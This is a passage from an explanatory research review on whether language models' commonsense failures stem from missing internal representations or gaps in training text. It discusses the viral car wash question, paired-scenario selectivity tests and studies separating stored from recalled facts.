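# Telling a missing representation from missing training data when a language model fails at commonsense reasoning

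## What the two explanations claim

Large language models, including ones that solve difficult mathematical problems, sometimes give wrong answers to everyday questions that almost any adult would get right. Researchers have two common explanations. One, the representational deficit, is that the model has no usable internal representation of the everyday fact needed to answer the question. The other, the training-data limitation, is that the text the model learned from did not supply that fact, or did not show how people use it. It matters which explanation is right because they call for different repairs. They are hard to separate because the training text shapes the model's representations.

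### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

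The predictions depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and when it is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one. The weights come to encode facts because doing so improves the predictions. For example, a model can better complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" if its weights somehow encode that these are flowers. Developers then train the model further, in stages called fine-tuning or post-training, on instructions with suitable responses, pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and problems with checkable answers.

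When a user asks a question, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 of them according to Chang and Bergen's survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). The list at one layer, for one position in the text, is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

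$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state from the layer below. The attention term (MHA) brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term (FFN) adds the result of a computation on the position's own numbers. So the hidden state is a running total to which every layer contributes. After the last layer, $L$, the model computes

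$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN rescales the final hidden state, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A fact can be in the weights, which are the same for every question, or in the hidden states, which the model computes anew each time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that rewording a prompt changes the hidden states but not the weights.

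### Why everyday facts are a special case

A commonsense fact is something about everyday objects, people or situations that nearly everyone knows and rarely states. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such facts with "referenced" knowledge, roughly the kind found in encyclopaedias, textbooks and laws. For example, it is commonsense that mountains are high, but Mount Fuji's height of 3,776 metres is referenced knowledge. The paper also quotes Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project set out to record commonsense facts for computers. Lenat gives "You have to be awake to eat" as an example of a sentence unlikely to appear even in a children's encyclopaedia.

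*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) observes that a learning algorithm therefore cannot count on finding the fact directly in text. The habit of writing down the unusual and leaving out the obvious is called reporting bias. But text can convey a fact without stating it. In an example from *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), "The cat sat on the mat" implies that the mat was under the cat.

A model can also fail because it doesn't identify the fact a question requires, however often people write that fact down. Unlike "How high is Mount Fuji?", an everyday question usually doesn't specify the fact needed to answer it, so the model has to pick that fact out of the thousands that are true of the situation and combine it with what the question does mention. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this difficulty to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described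 in 1969, and uses the example of a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, an older model, did well on commonsense tests but was similarly limited in identifying which knowledge a question required.

Well-known tests mix commonsense questions with questions of factual recall. Do and colleagues estimated that about 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, and 56% of those in CommonsenseQA 2.0, depend on referenced knowledge, such as whether a male seahorse can give birth. Three of the four 2023 models they tried scored roughly 4 to 7 points lower on the commonsense questions than on the referenced-knowledge ones. They had labelled only about 300 questions per test, so for any single model a gap of that size could easily be chance. Sorting the questions is more useful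 than the score gap, because it identifies those, like the seahorse question, where a wrong answer shows only a failure of recall.

### Stored, active, decodable, used

Suppose someone is locked out of their house and asks a language model whether to use the spare key in the kitchen drawer or call a locksmith, who charges £90. The model recommends the spare key because it is free. But the drawer is behind the locked door, so the correct answer is to call the locksmith.

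One possible explanation is that the model never stored the fact. A fact is stored if the weights hold it in a form that some input can bring out. If it was never stored, the model fails even when the user asks directly whether a person standing outside a locked house can reach the kitchen drawer. This standard for storage is deliberately low, since one successful input is enough. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard in its tests of facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original page, but as known only if the model can usually answer all of four differently worded questions. A model can therefore encode a fact without knowing it in this sense. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews earlier findings on recall failures, including cases in which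 a model ranks the correct answer first but still fails to produce it in a large number of attempts.

A stored fact may also fail to become active, which means it isn't present in the hidden states while the model answers a particular question. For example, the model answers correctly when asked directly about the drawer, but on the locksmith question its hidden states carry a comparison of prices and nothing about which side of the door the drawer is on. The standard example of a fact that does become active comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then predicted Austin (summarized in the news article *Ordinary LLMs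 Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*).

Information is decodable if a separately trained classifier, or probe, can read it from the hidden states. This condition concerns the information's format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye. The signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but the signal is so tangled that the brain must process it further before a simple readout can recover that identity. Similarly, the hidden states might carry the drawer's location in a pattern that no simple classifier can read and that the later layers cannot turn into an answer. If the later layers can use a pattern that the classifier misses, the classifier was too simple and the model is not at fault. Stored, active and used are successive steps from the weights to the answer, while decodable is a measurement and not one of those steps.

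Finally, the drawer's location may be decodable from the hidden states even though the model doesn't use it to answer. If the model does use a fact, changing that information in the hidden states changes the answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little", which shows that it was using those values. Much decodable information may fail this test. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies how models learn to compute features that an ideal predictor wouldn't need, such as the positions of board-game pieces that don't affect the possible next moves.

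Sometimes the break is visible in the answer itself. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave twelve models 1,145 questions about tasks that cannot work as described. In 44.0% of its answers GLM-5.1, one of the twelve, acknowledged the obstacle and went along with the request anyway. (They selected questions that had already defeated a strong model, so the figure is no guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.)

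Much confusion comes from using "representation" in several senses at once. Baker and colleagues separate three in current use: an internal state that carries information, one whose information is useful or in a usable format, and one that the system actually uses. In the loosest sense, green leaves represent past sunlight, and a model represents the drawer as soon as the word "drawer" enters the prompt, so nobody could diagnose a missing representation by that standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the internal activity correlate with the property, that the model use it, and that the model be able to get the property wrong. The last condition allows for a model that places the drawer somewhere wrong, say on the porch, which is a different fault from having no location for it. *Representation in large language models* (2025)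 objects that Harding's version of such criteria (2023) gives up generality by tying representation to a particular task. That is a fair objection to a general theory, but a researcher diagnosing one wrong answer wants the tie to a task.

A representational deficit means that the model has not stored the fact, or has stored it in a form it cannot use when answering. Calderon and colleagues describe a fact that a model can recall in only one direction. The model may answer correctly that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

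### Why both can be true

The representational deficit describes the state a model is in, while the training-data limitation describes how it got there. Both can be true at once, just as a patient can be short of iron and eat badly, and either can be true without the other. The table shows what each combination would look like for the locked-out householder.

| | The model represents the fact | The model does not represent the fact |
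|---|---|---|
| The text supplied the fact | Asked outright about the drawer, the model answers correctly in any wording. It still recommends the spare key. | The training text has many passages in which people locked out cannot get at things indoors, yet the model fails even when asked outright. A larger model trained on the same text may succeed. |
| The text did not supply the fact | No passage puts the fact into words, but the model answers correctly when asked outright, by combining what it learned about drawers, kitchens and locked doors. | The model fails in every wording. An otherwise identical model succeeds after training on text that includes the fact. |

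If the training text lacked a fact and the model lacks it too, both explanations are probably true. If the text covered the fact amply and the model still lacks it, the deficit is real but is caused by something other than missing training data. A model can also answer correctly about a fact its training text lacked, though such successes are less reliable. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models could not reproduce in their original context but could answer questions about after reasoning. They treat these cases as less reliable because the model may be guessing or their tests may have missed a stored fact.

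A model may answer a question wrongly even though its training text included the relevant fact and the model represents it. This case defeats the missing-representation explanation, but the training data could still be at fault. Training text can omit a fact, state it too rarely or always in the same form, or never show anyone acting on it. For example, it might state a thousand times that kitchens are inside houses but never describe someone leaving a spare key in one.

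### Other causes, and what depends on the answer

Four other causes can produce the same wrong answer. One is that the model is too small. Jurafsky and Martin name model size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation as the main determinants of performance. A small model may fail to retain a fact that appeared many times in its training text, so it can lack a representation even when the training data was sufficient.

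The training objective may also cause the failure. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, argue that predicting the next word is enough to master the form of a language but not necessarily its use in the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the related point that pretraining favours whatever internal states help to match the text, so a false but simpler picture of the world is good enough if it predicts well. For example, people who mention a spare key in writing may mostly go on to use it. If so, "use the spare" is a likely continuation of the text even though it is a bad answer to the question, regardless of what the model's weights encode about drawers.

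Fine-tuning can change this for better or worse. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, as Hofweber and colleagues note. But Chang and Bergen cite evidence that fine-tuned models pick up accidental patterns in the new data and can "forget" some of what they learned in pretraining. A fact missing from the finished chatbot may have been present before fine-tuning, in which case searching the pretraining text for a gap won't explain the failure.

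The model may instead have misread the question. Jurafsky and Martin report that language models avoid asking for clarification and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. A model that took "the kitchen drawer" to mean a drawer in a neighbour's kitchen would be reasoning correctly about a different situation.

Each diagnosis calls for a different fix. If the text lacked the fact, developers can add text. If the text stated the fact in only one stock form, or never showed it being applied, more of the same text may not help, and developers need to change the wording. If the model is too small, they need a larger one. If the model has stored the fact but doesn't use it, they need to change the prompt or fine-tune the model. Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions, including one that told the model to check first that the task was feasible, and all three substantially improved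 the results of both models they tested.

Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing encoding failures to model size or training text and recall failures to post-training. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of them but failed to recall 25–33% unless they first worked through intermediate steps. On that evidence, more text would do little for the strongest models. But the facts came from Wikipedia, so all of them had been written down, and the result doesn't show whether more text would help with facts that people leave unsaid. Getting the diagnosis right matters because pretraining a large model again on different text is very expensive, while a new prompt costs almost nothing to try.

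## Establishing what the model got wrong

A researcher has to know what a model got wrong before asking why. For example, a model may recommend walking to a car wash to get a car washed. It may give that answer every time or one time in ten, and for every wording of the question or only one. The answer may reflect an assumption that the car is already there, or a tendency to recommend walking for any short trip, whatever the errand. A missing fact about car washes would explain only some of these patterns.

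### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The post went viral, and within days Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to them (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

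Judging by a single try would have underrated GLM-4.7 and overrated Perplexity's Sonar. GLM-4.7 was wrong on its first try but right in 6 of 10 repeats. Sonar was right on its first try, but its reasoning had nothing to do with where the car was. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In its ten repeats, Sonar produced much the same essay but concluded every time that the user should walk.

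Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the correct answer "isn't accessible to" the 33 models that never chose "drive". A model that answers correctly a fifth of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. And one of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials when different instructions came before the question.

Wunderlich also had the company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. Only 71.5% chose "drive". It is hard to believe that the rest don't know a car must be present to be washed. Some presumably answered too fast, read the question differently, or clicked at random. People can know the fact and still get the question wrong, so a model's wrong answer isn't by itself evidence that the fact is missing.

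### Is the question clear enough?

Many people online objected that the question is a bad one because it never says where the car is, and someone who asks about walking to a car wash might have left the car there. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what a user intends, and points out that people would soon tire of a model that always asked. Some wrong answers do look like misreadings. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 told Wunderlich to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

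*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was at home and that the user's car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. With this information, which should settle where the car is, the model went from 0 correct answers in 20 to 6 in 20. So ambiguity can account for some of this model's failures but not most of them.

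The objection still has some force. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a test from everyday scenarios on which human raters had to agree. The car wash scenario was among the candidates they dropped, because it failed their checks even after a rewrite. They don't record whether the main question failed or one of its variants. The question has also since become famous. Danilevsky says models have now learned the example, so a correct answer today shows very little.

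### How caution can produce a correct answer

Li and colleagues make the more general complaint that a model may answer "drive" either because it takes account of the need to bring the car or because it habitually chooses the safer-looking option. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two, because nothing then rules out walking. A model that takes account of whether the car is needed switches to "walk", while a model with the habit still says "drive".

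They call the option that respects the hidden constraint the constraint-heavy action (here, driving), and they define a model's selectivity as

$$S = P(\text{constraint-heavy action} \mid \text{constraint applies}) - P(\text{constraint-heavy action} \mid \text{constraint removed})$$

A model that gets both versions right every time has a selectivity of 1. If a model always outputs "drive", its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, where the constraint always applies.

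To measure this, they wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in each version, the better action differed between versions, and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models the questions, seven times each. The table shows results for five of the models and the human raters. Its last two columns count the scenarios in which a model usually gave the same answer to both versions.

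| | Constraint-heavy action when the constraint applies | Same action when it doesn't | Selectivity | Constraint-heavy both times | Shortcut both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 39 | 19 |
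| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – |

GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-heavy action 92% of the time when it was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The raters' figures, 0.96 and 0.10, give about 0.87 before rounding. On an ordinary test the model would look almost as good as the people, about five points behind. On selectivity it is 26 points behind. (The human figure is somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep.)

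All ten models erred more often by applying a constraint that wasn't there than by missing one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 scenarios it usually chose the action that fit the constraint, both in the version with the constraint and in the version without it. Its correct answers in those scenarios therefore aren't evidence that it took the constraint into account. Its errors there don't suggest a missing fact either. For example, if a model won't recommend carrying a lamp, that doesn't suggest it lacks the fact that couches are heavy.

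The car wash kind of failure is still real, and it is concentrated in one kind of scenario. In 16 of the 100 scenarios, an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. When the constraint-heavy action was correct in these scenarios, the ten models chose it only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average, five months after the car wash question went viral. If models had learned the viral example by then, some of them often failed to apply it to this similar case. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the scenarios of this kind right, and models released since July may well do better than the rest.

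Li and colleagues found the same concentration in HOB, a broader set of 500 prompts that they ran on 14 models. Accuracy averaged 61.5% where an object had to be present and 82–93% elsewhere. Accuracy also rose as the cue for the shortcut weakened. Across 19 scenarios, it was 70.0% with a strong cue (for example, the car wash is 50 metres away), 76.1% with a medium cue (a ten-minute walk away) and 84.3% with a weak cue (two miles away). HOB is less useful for measuring selectivity, because the two prompts in each pair differ by about ten words on average rather than by one fact. In a check of 100 HOB pairs, only 4 were as closely matched as those in CORE-100.

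### What happens as the distance changes

To see how the cue and the constraint combine, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven models with public weights, which let them read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, without having the model write anything. The score was

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

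at distance $d$, so a positive score favours walking. For comparison they asked the same question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance, because no distance makes it sensible to leave the car behind. What they found was closer to

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

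where $\delta$ is a negative number that differs from model to model. The car wash curve falls with distance just as the coffee curve does, only from a lower starting point.

Qwen3-32B's score for coffee 10 metres away is +8.4, which means that "walk" is about 4,400 times as probable as "drive". For a car wash 10 metres away the score is +4.9, or about 130 times. Mentioning the car wash therefore makes a large difference, but the answer is still "walk". The model doesn't favour driving until the car wash is 2 kilometres away, and by then it is presumably responding to the distance and not to the car.

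GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to get the question right, and it did so because its preference for walking is weak. It barely prefers walking even for coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so an average shift of −2.5 is enough to keep it on the "drive" side. The much smaller Qwen3-4B has an average shift four times as large (−10.1) but fails because it prefers walking so strongly (+26.7 for the same coffee). Which model seems to understand car washes therefore depends on whether we judge by the car wash question alone, which favours GPT-OSS-120B, or by how far the car wash moves the score, which favours Qwen3-4B.

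Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but for Qwen3-8B the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 metres and averages only 4.9 over all distances. Their main evidence that the curves share a shape is a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model and scenario, but any two curves that both fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. In one scenario, driving to a tyre shop with a flat tyre, the average shift for Qwen3.5-27B was a negligible −0.2. Even so, no model had the flat curve one would expect if the constraint determined the answer.

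The curves suggest, but can't prove, that the fact has some influence on the answer and the distance outweighs it. If so, the fact is stored, active and used but given too little weight, which would count against a representational deficit as the explanation of this failure. But a model might make "drive" more probable because the word "car" is in the question, without representing where the car has to be, and that would lower the curve too. The coffee shop comparison doesn't rule this out, because it removes the car wash along with the constraint. In a separate test, Li and colleagues blanked out or replaced the user's goal, "get my car washed", and left the car wash as the destination. This changed the scores less than altering the distance did, and not always in the same direction, roughly as expected if much of the shift came from the words "car wash". The edited questions are rather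 odd, though, so this isn't strong evidence either. Varying the distance for a gift-card errand to the same car wash would be a better comparison. Even then, showing that the model uses the fact would require an intervention on its hidden states, and Li and colleagues say that their claims concern only behaviour.

### Questions with an impossible premise

Wu and colleagues claim to have settled whether models that fail such questions lack the commonsense knowledge or have it and don't apply it. They concluded that the models have it. Their questions describe impossible tasks with many numerical details. In one, a crew has to carry 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The right response is to say that the plan can't work. Claude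 Opus 4.7 did this most often, 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve models did it less than 30% of the time. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on every request where the model had pointed out the impossibility but gone along anyway. In one version of the retest, they dropped the story and asked only about the physical claim behind it. The models then gave a sound answer in 90–97% of cases.

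This result supports less than Wu and colleagues conclude. They re-asked only the questions on which the model had already identified the problem, so it unsurprisingly had the knowledge. They didn't re-ask the questions on which the model's answer never mentioned the problem, and those are the answers that might come from a missing fact. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models, such answers made up 59.7% of the total, while the answers to the re-asked questions made up 16.1%.

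The other weakness is that every question has an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. When told to check feasibility first, GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 57.4% of questions, up from 25.9%. That could reflect better checking or just a greater readiness to object, and we can't tell which without matching questions about feasible plans. Li and colleagues found this problem when they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy when the constraint applied hardly changed, but it chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint.

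The two benchmarks also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps set by Wu and colleagues. GPT-5.4 came ninth out of ten on CORE-100 and avoided 41.2%. One likely reason is that CORE-100 always offers the right action as one of two options, whereas the trap questions require the model to turn down what the user asked for. A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, so "fails at commonsense" doesn't describe a failure precisely enough to explain it.

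### When the same model fails and succeeds

Changing only the instructions gives stronger evidence that a fact is stored. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no instructions wrongly answered "walk" in all 20 trials. Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Also telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, produced 17 correct answers in 20 trials. In all 17, the model had described the task as something to do with the car. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there.

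The instructions say nothing about cars, so the fact must have come from the model's weights. The experiment used a single question and had no version without the constraint, so it can't show that the model became more selective. The same instructions might also make it choose to drive to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. But a general leaning towards "drive" wouldn't explain why the written task statements were about getting the car there.

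Li and colleagues also gave their models a version of each CORE-100 question that stated the prerequisite fact, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 80% to 97%, while adding an irrelevant clause of the same length had no effect. This gain doesn't show whether the model had never stored the fact or had stored it but failed to use it, because stating the fact would help in either case.

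The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows how fragile the success can be. With the same four steps in a ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 out of 100. With the steps inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, it scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state a conclusion before going through the steps. In one trial outside the main experiment, the answer began with "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the user has to drive the car there.

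This example is probably not typical. In the condition that scored 0 out of 20, no answer mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt asks for most answers to be 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room to correct a mistake. It also differs from the short prompt in length, persona and many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the order of reasoning as the cause. The experiment does show that the same model, with the same weights, can get this question right every time or never, depending on the text that comes before it. Someone who tested only the coaching product might have looked for a gap in the training text that didn't exist.

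We can't conclude that better instructions fix the general problem. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, including one to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, of 0.04. Three of the models had little room to improve when the constraint applied. The fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, had more room but got slightly worse at those questions when told to break down the goal.

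### What to settle before looking inside the model

The first requirement is paired questions. In the earlier example of the locked-out householder, moving the spare key from the kitchen drawer to the garden shed should change the right answer from calling a locksmith to using the key. If a model recommends the spare key in both versions, its answer does not depend on where the key is, which is the pattern a missing fact could produce. Recommending the locksmith both times is just a cautious default, and probing the model's hidden states for the drawer's location would not help explain its answers.

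Each version needs several phrasings and more than one scenario. In the distance experiments, Qwen3-8B favoured "walk" in all six phrasings of the car wash question but got four of the six phrasings of the tyre shop question right. The method of collecting the answer also affects the result. GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" in all six car wash phrasings when Li and colleagues read its probabilities, but answered "drive" only once in ten when Wunderlich had it choose and give its reasoning.

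Ten samples are too few for most purposes, and collecting more takes little effort. GPT-5 gave 7 correct answers out of 10, which Wunderlich treats as level with the average person, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The scoring needs checking too. The first automatic scorer in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* searched for the words "walk" and "drive", found both in nearly every answer, and gave every condition 0%. Li and colleagues tested an AI grader that was given the hidden constraint for each scenario. When the constraint was removed from the scenarios, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong, so each version of a scenario needs to be graded against its own correct answer.

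Finally, people should answer the same questions in the same format, preferably people who did not help choose the questions. A model that answers "drive" 70% of the time has a problem that needs explaining if 95% of people give that answer, but if only 71.5% of people do, researchers should examine the question first.

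## Testing whether the knowledge comes out under other conditions

Once a failure is confirmed, the easiest next step is to ask for the fact in other ways. If the model produces the fact in response to any fair input, it had stored the fact, and something else caused the original failure. An input is fair if it neither contains the fact nor makes it easy to guess. For example, asking whether a person locked out of a house can reach its kitchen drawer is reasonably fair, but adding that the drawer is behind the locked door would make the question unfair.

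A success is evidence that the model stored the fact, but a failure doesn't show that the fact is missing, because researchers may not have found the right input yet. The method needs no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models. Most of the careful studies use encyclopaedic facts, and their methods need some adapting to test everyday ones.

### Five profiles for a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from stored facts it can't retrieve (lost keys). They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each.

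Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. The model receives the opening of the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence that states the fact or answers a question about it. In one example, the text states that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. Four more questions leave out the passage. They ask who the bassist was and which band Paterson formed with the other three, each in two wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

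Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with thinking (working through intermediate steps before answering) and eight times without. An AI grader marked the responses, and the grade for a question $q$ was

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

Partly correct and unclassifiable responses don't count. A model passes a question if $g(q) > 0.5$. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks without thinking, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions that lack the passage.

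Take an invented fact, that the engineer Edith Marrow designed the Wexley Footbridge. A model answering without thinking might score as follows.

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | $g(q)$ | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 | no |
| Read the passage, then answer | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| Who designed the Wexley Footbridge? | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | yes |
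| The same, reworded | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | yes |
| Which bridge did Edith Marrow design? | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| The same, reworded | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | yes |

The model encodes this fact, but it failed one of the last four questions, so the fact doesn't count as known. One more correct answer about Marrow's bridge would have made the profile "direct recall". If the model passes all four questions with thinking, the profile is "recall with thinking". If it still fails one, the profile is "recall failure". The other two profiles are for facts the model doesn't encode. The profile is "inference without encoding" if the model can answer with thinking and "encoding failure" if it can't.

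The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

| | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
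| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly every fact but often need thinking to recall it. For GPT-5, thinking recovered 21.5 of the 33.7 points of facts that it encoded but didn't recall directly, or 64%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts, compared with 5–20% of facts they hadn't encoded.

Training text usually includes Wikipedia, so the smallest Gemma model's many encoding failures probably owe more to its size than to missing text. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited fifth, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. If page visits are a fair guide to how often people write about something, these results suggest that scarcity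 in the training text affects how easily a large model recalls a fact more than whether it stores the fact.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others, which favours a finding of "stored but not recalled". Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six questions. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts and knowing only 0.8⁴ = 41%, even though the passage gave it no advantage. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the reported gap must arise this way.

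Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show storage, whereas a model that knows a fact shouldn't lose it when the wording or direction changes. That is reasonable as a definition of knowledge, but a narrower comparison is more useful for explaining why a model got one particular question wrong. Under the all-four rule, GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it encodes. It fails on 17% if we count only the two questions that ask for the same answer as the passage. So about half of the failures come from the reverse questions.

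Several robustness checks support the overall findings. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so luck can't explain their encoding scores. More than 10% of facts still came out only with thinking. Another grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Eight responses per question were enough to estimate the overall share of facts passed to within half a percentage point. But the verdict on a single fact can depend on one response, as it did for the footbridge, so a researcher who cares about a particular fact should collect many more.

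The model might also infer the answer from the passage instead of recalling it. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for the encoding tasks and told the model that selected the facts to reject guessable ones. In "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", for example, the country can be guessed from the city without knowing anything about the airline. Gemma3-1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a small model can't infer most answers from the passages, but a large model is better at guessing. A stricter control would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could then only succeed by inference.

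The multiple-choice results also suggest that the models stored the link in both directions. When the models had to produce the answer, nearly all of them found reverse questions harder than direct ones. With four options, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. However, a model can also do better on multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options. For example, one wrong option in the question about Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question itself identifies as the earlier group.

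### Whether thinking recalls a fact or derives it

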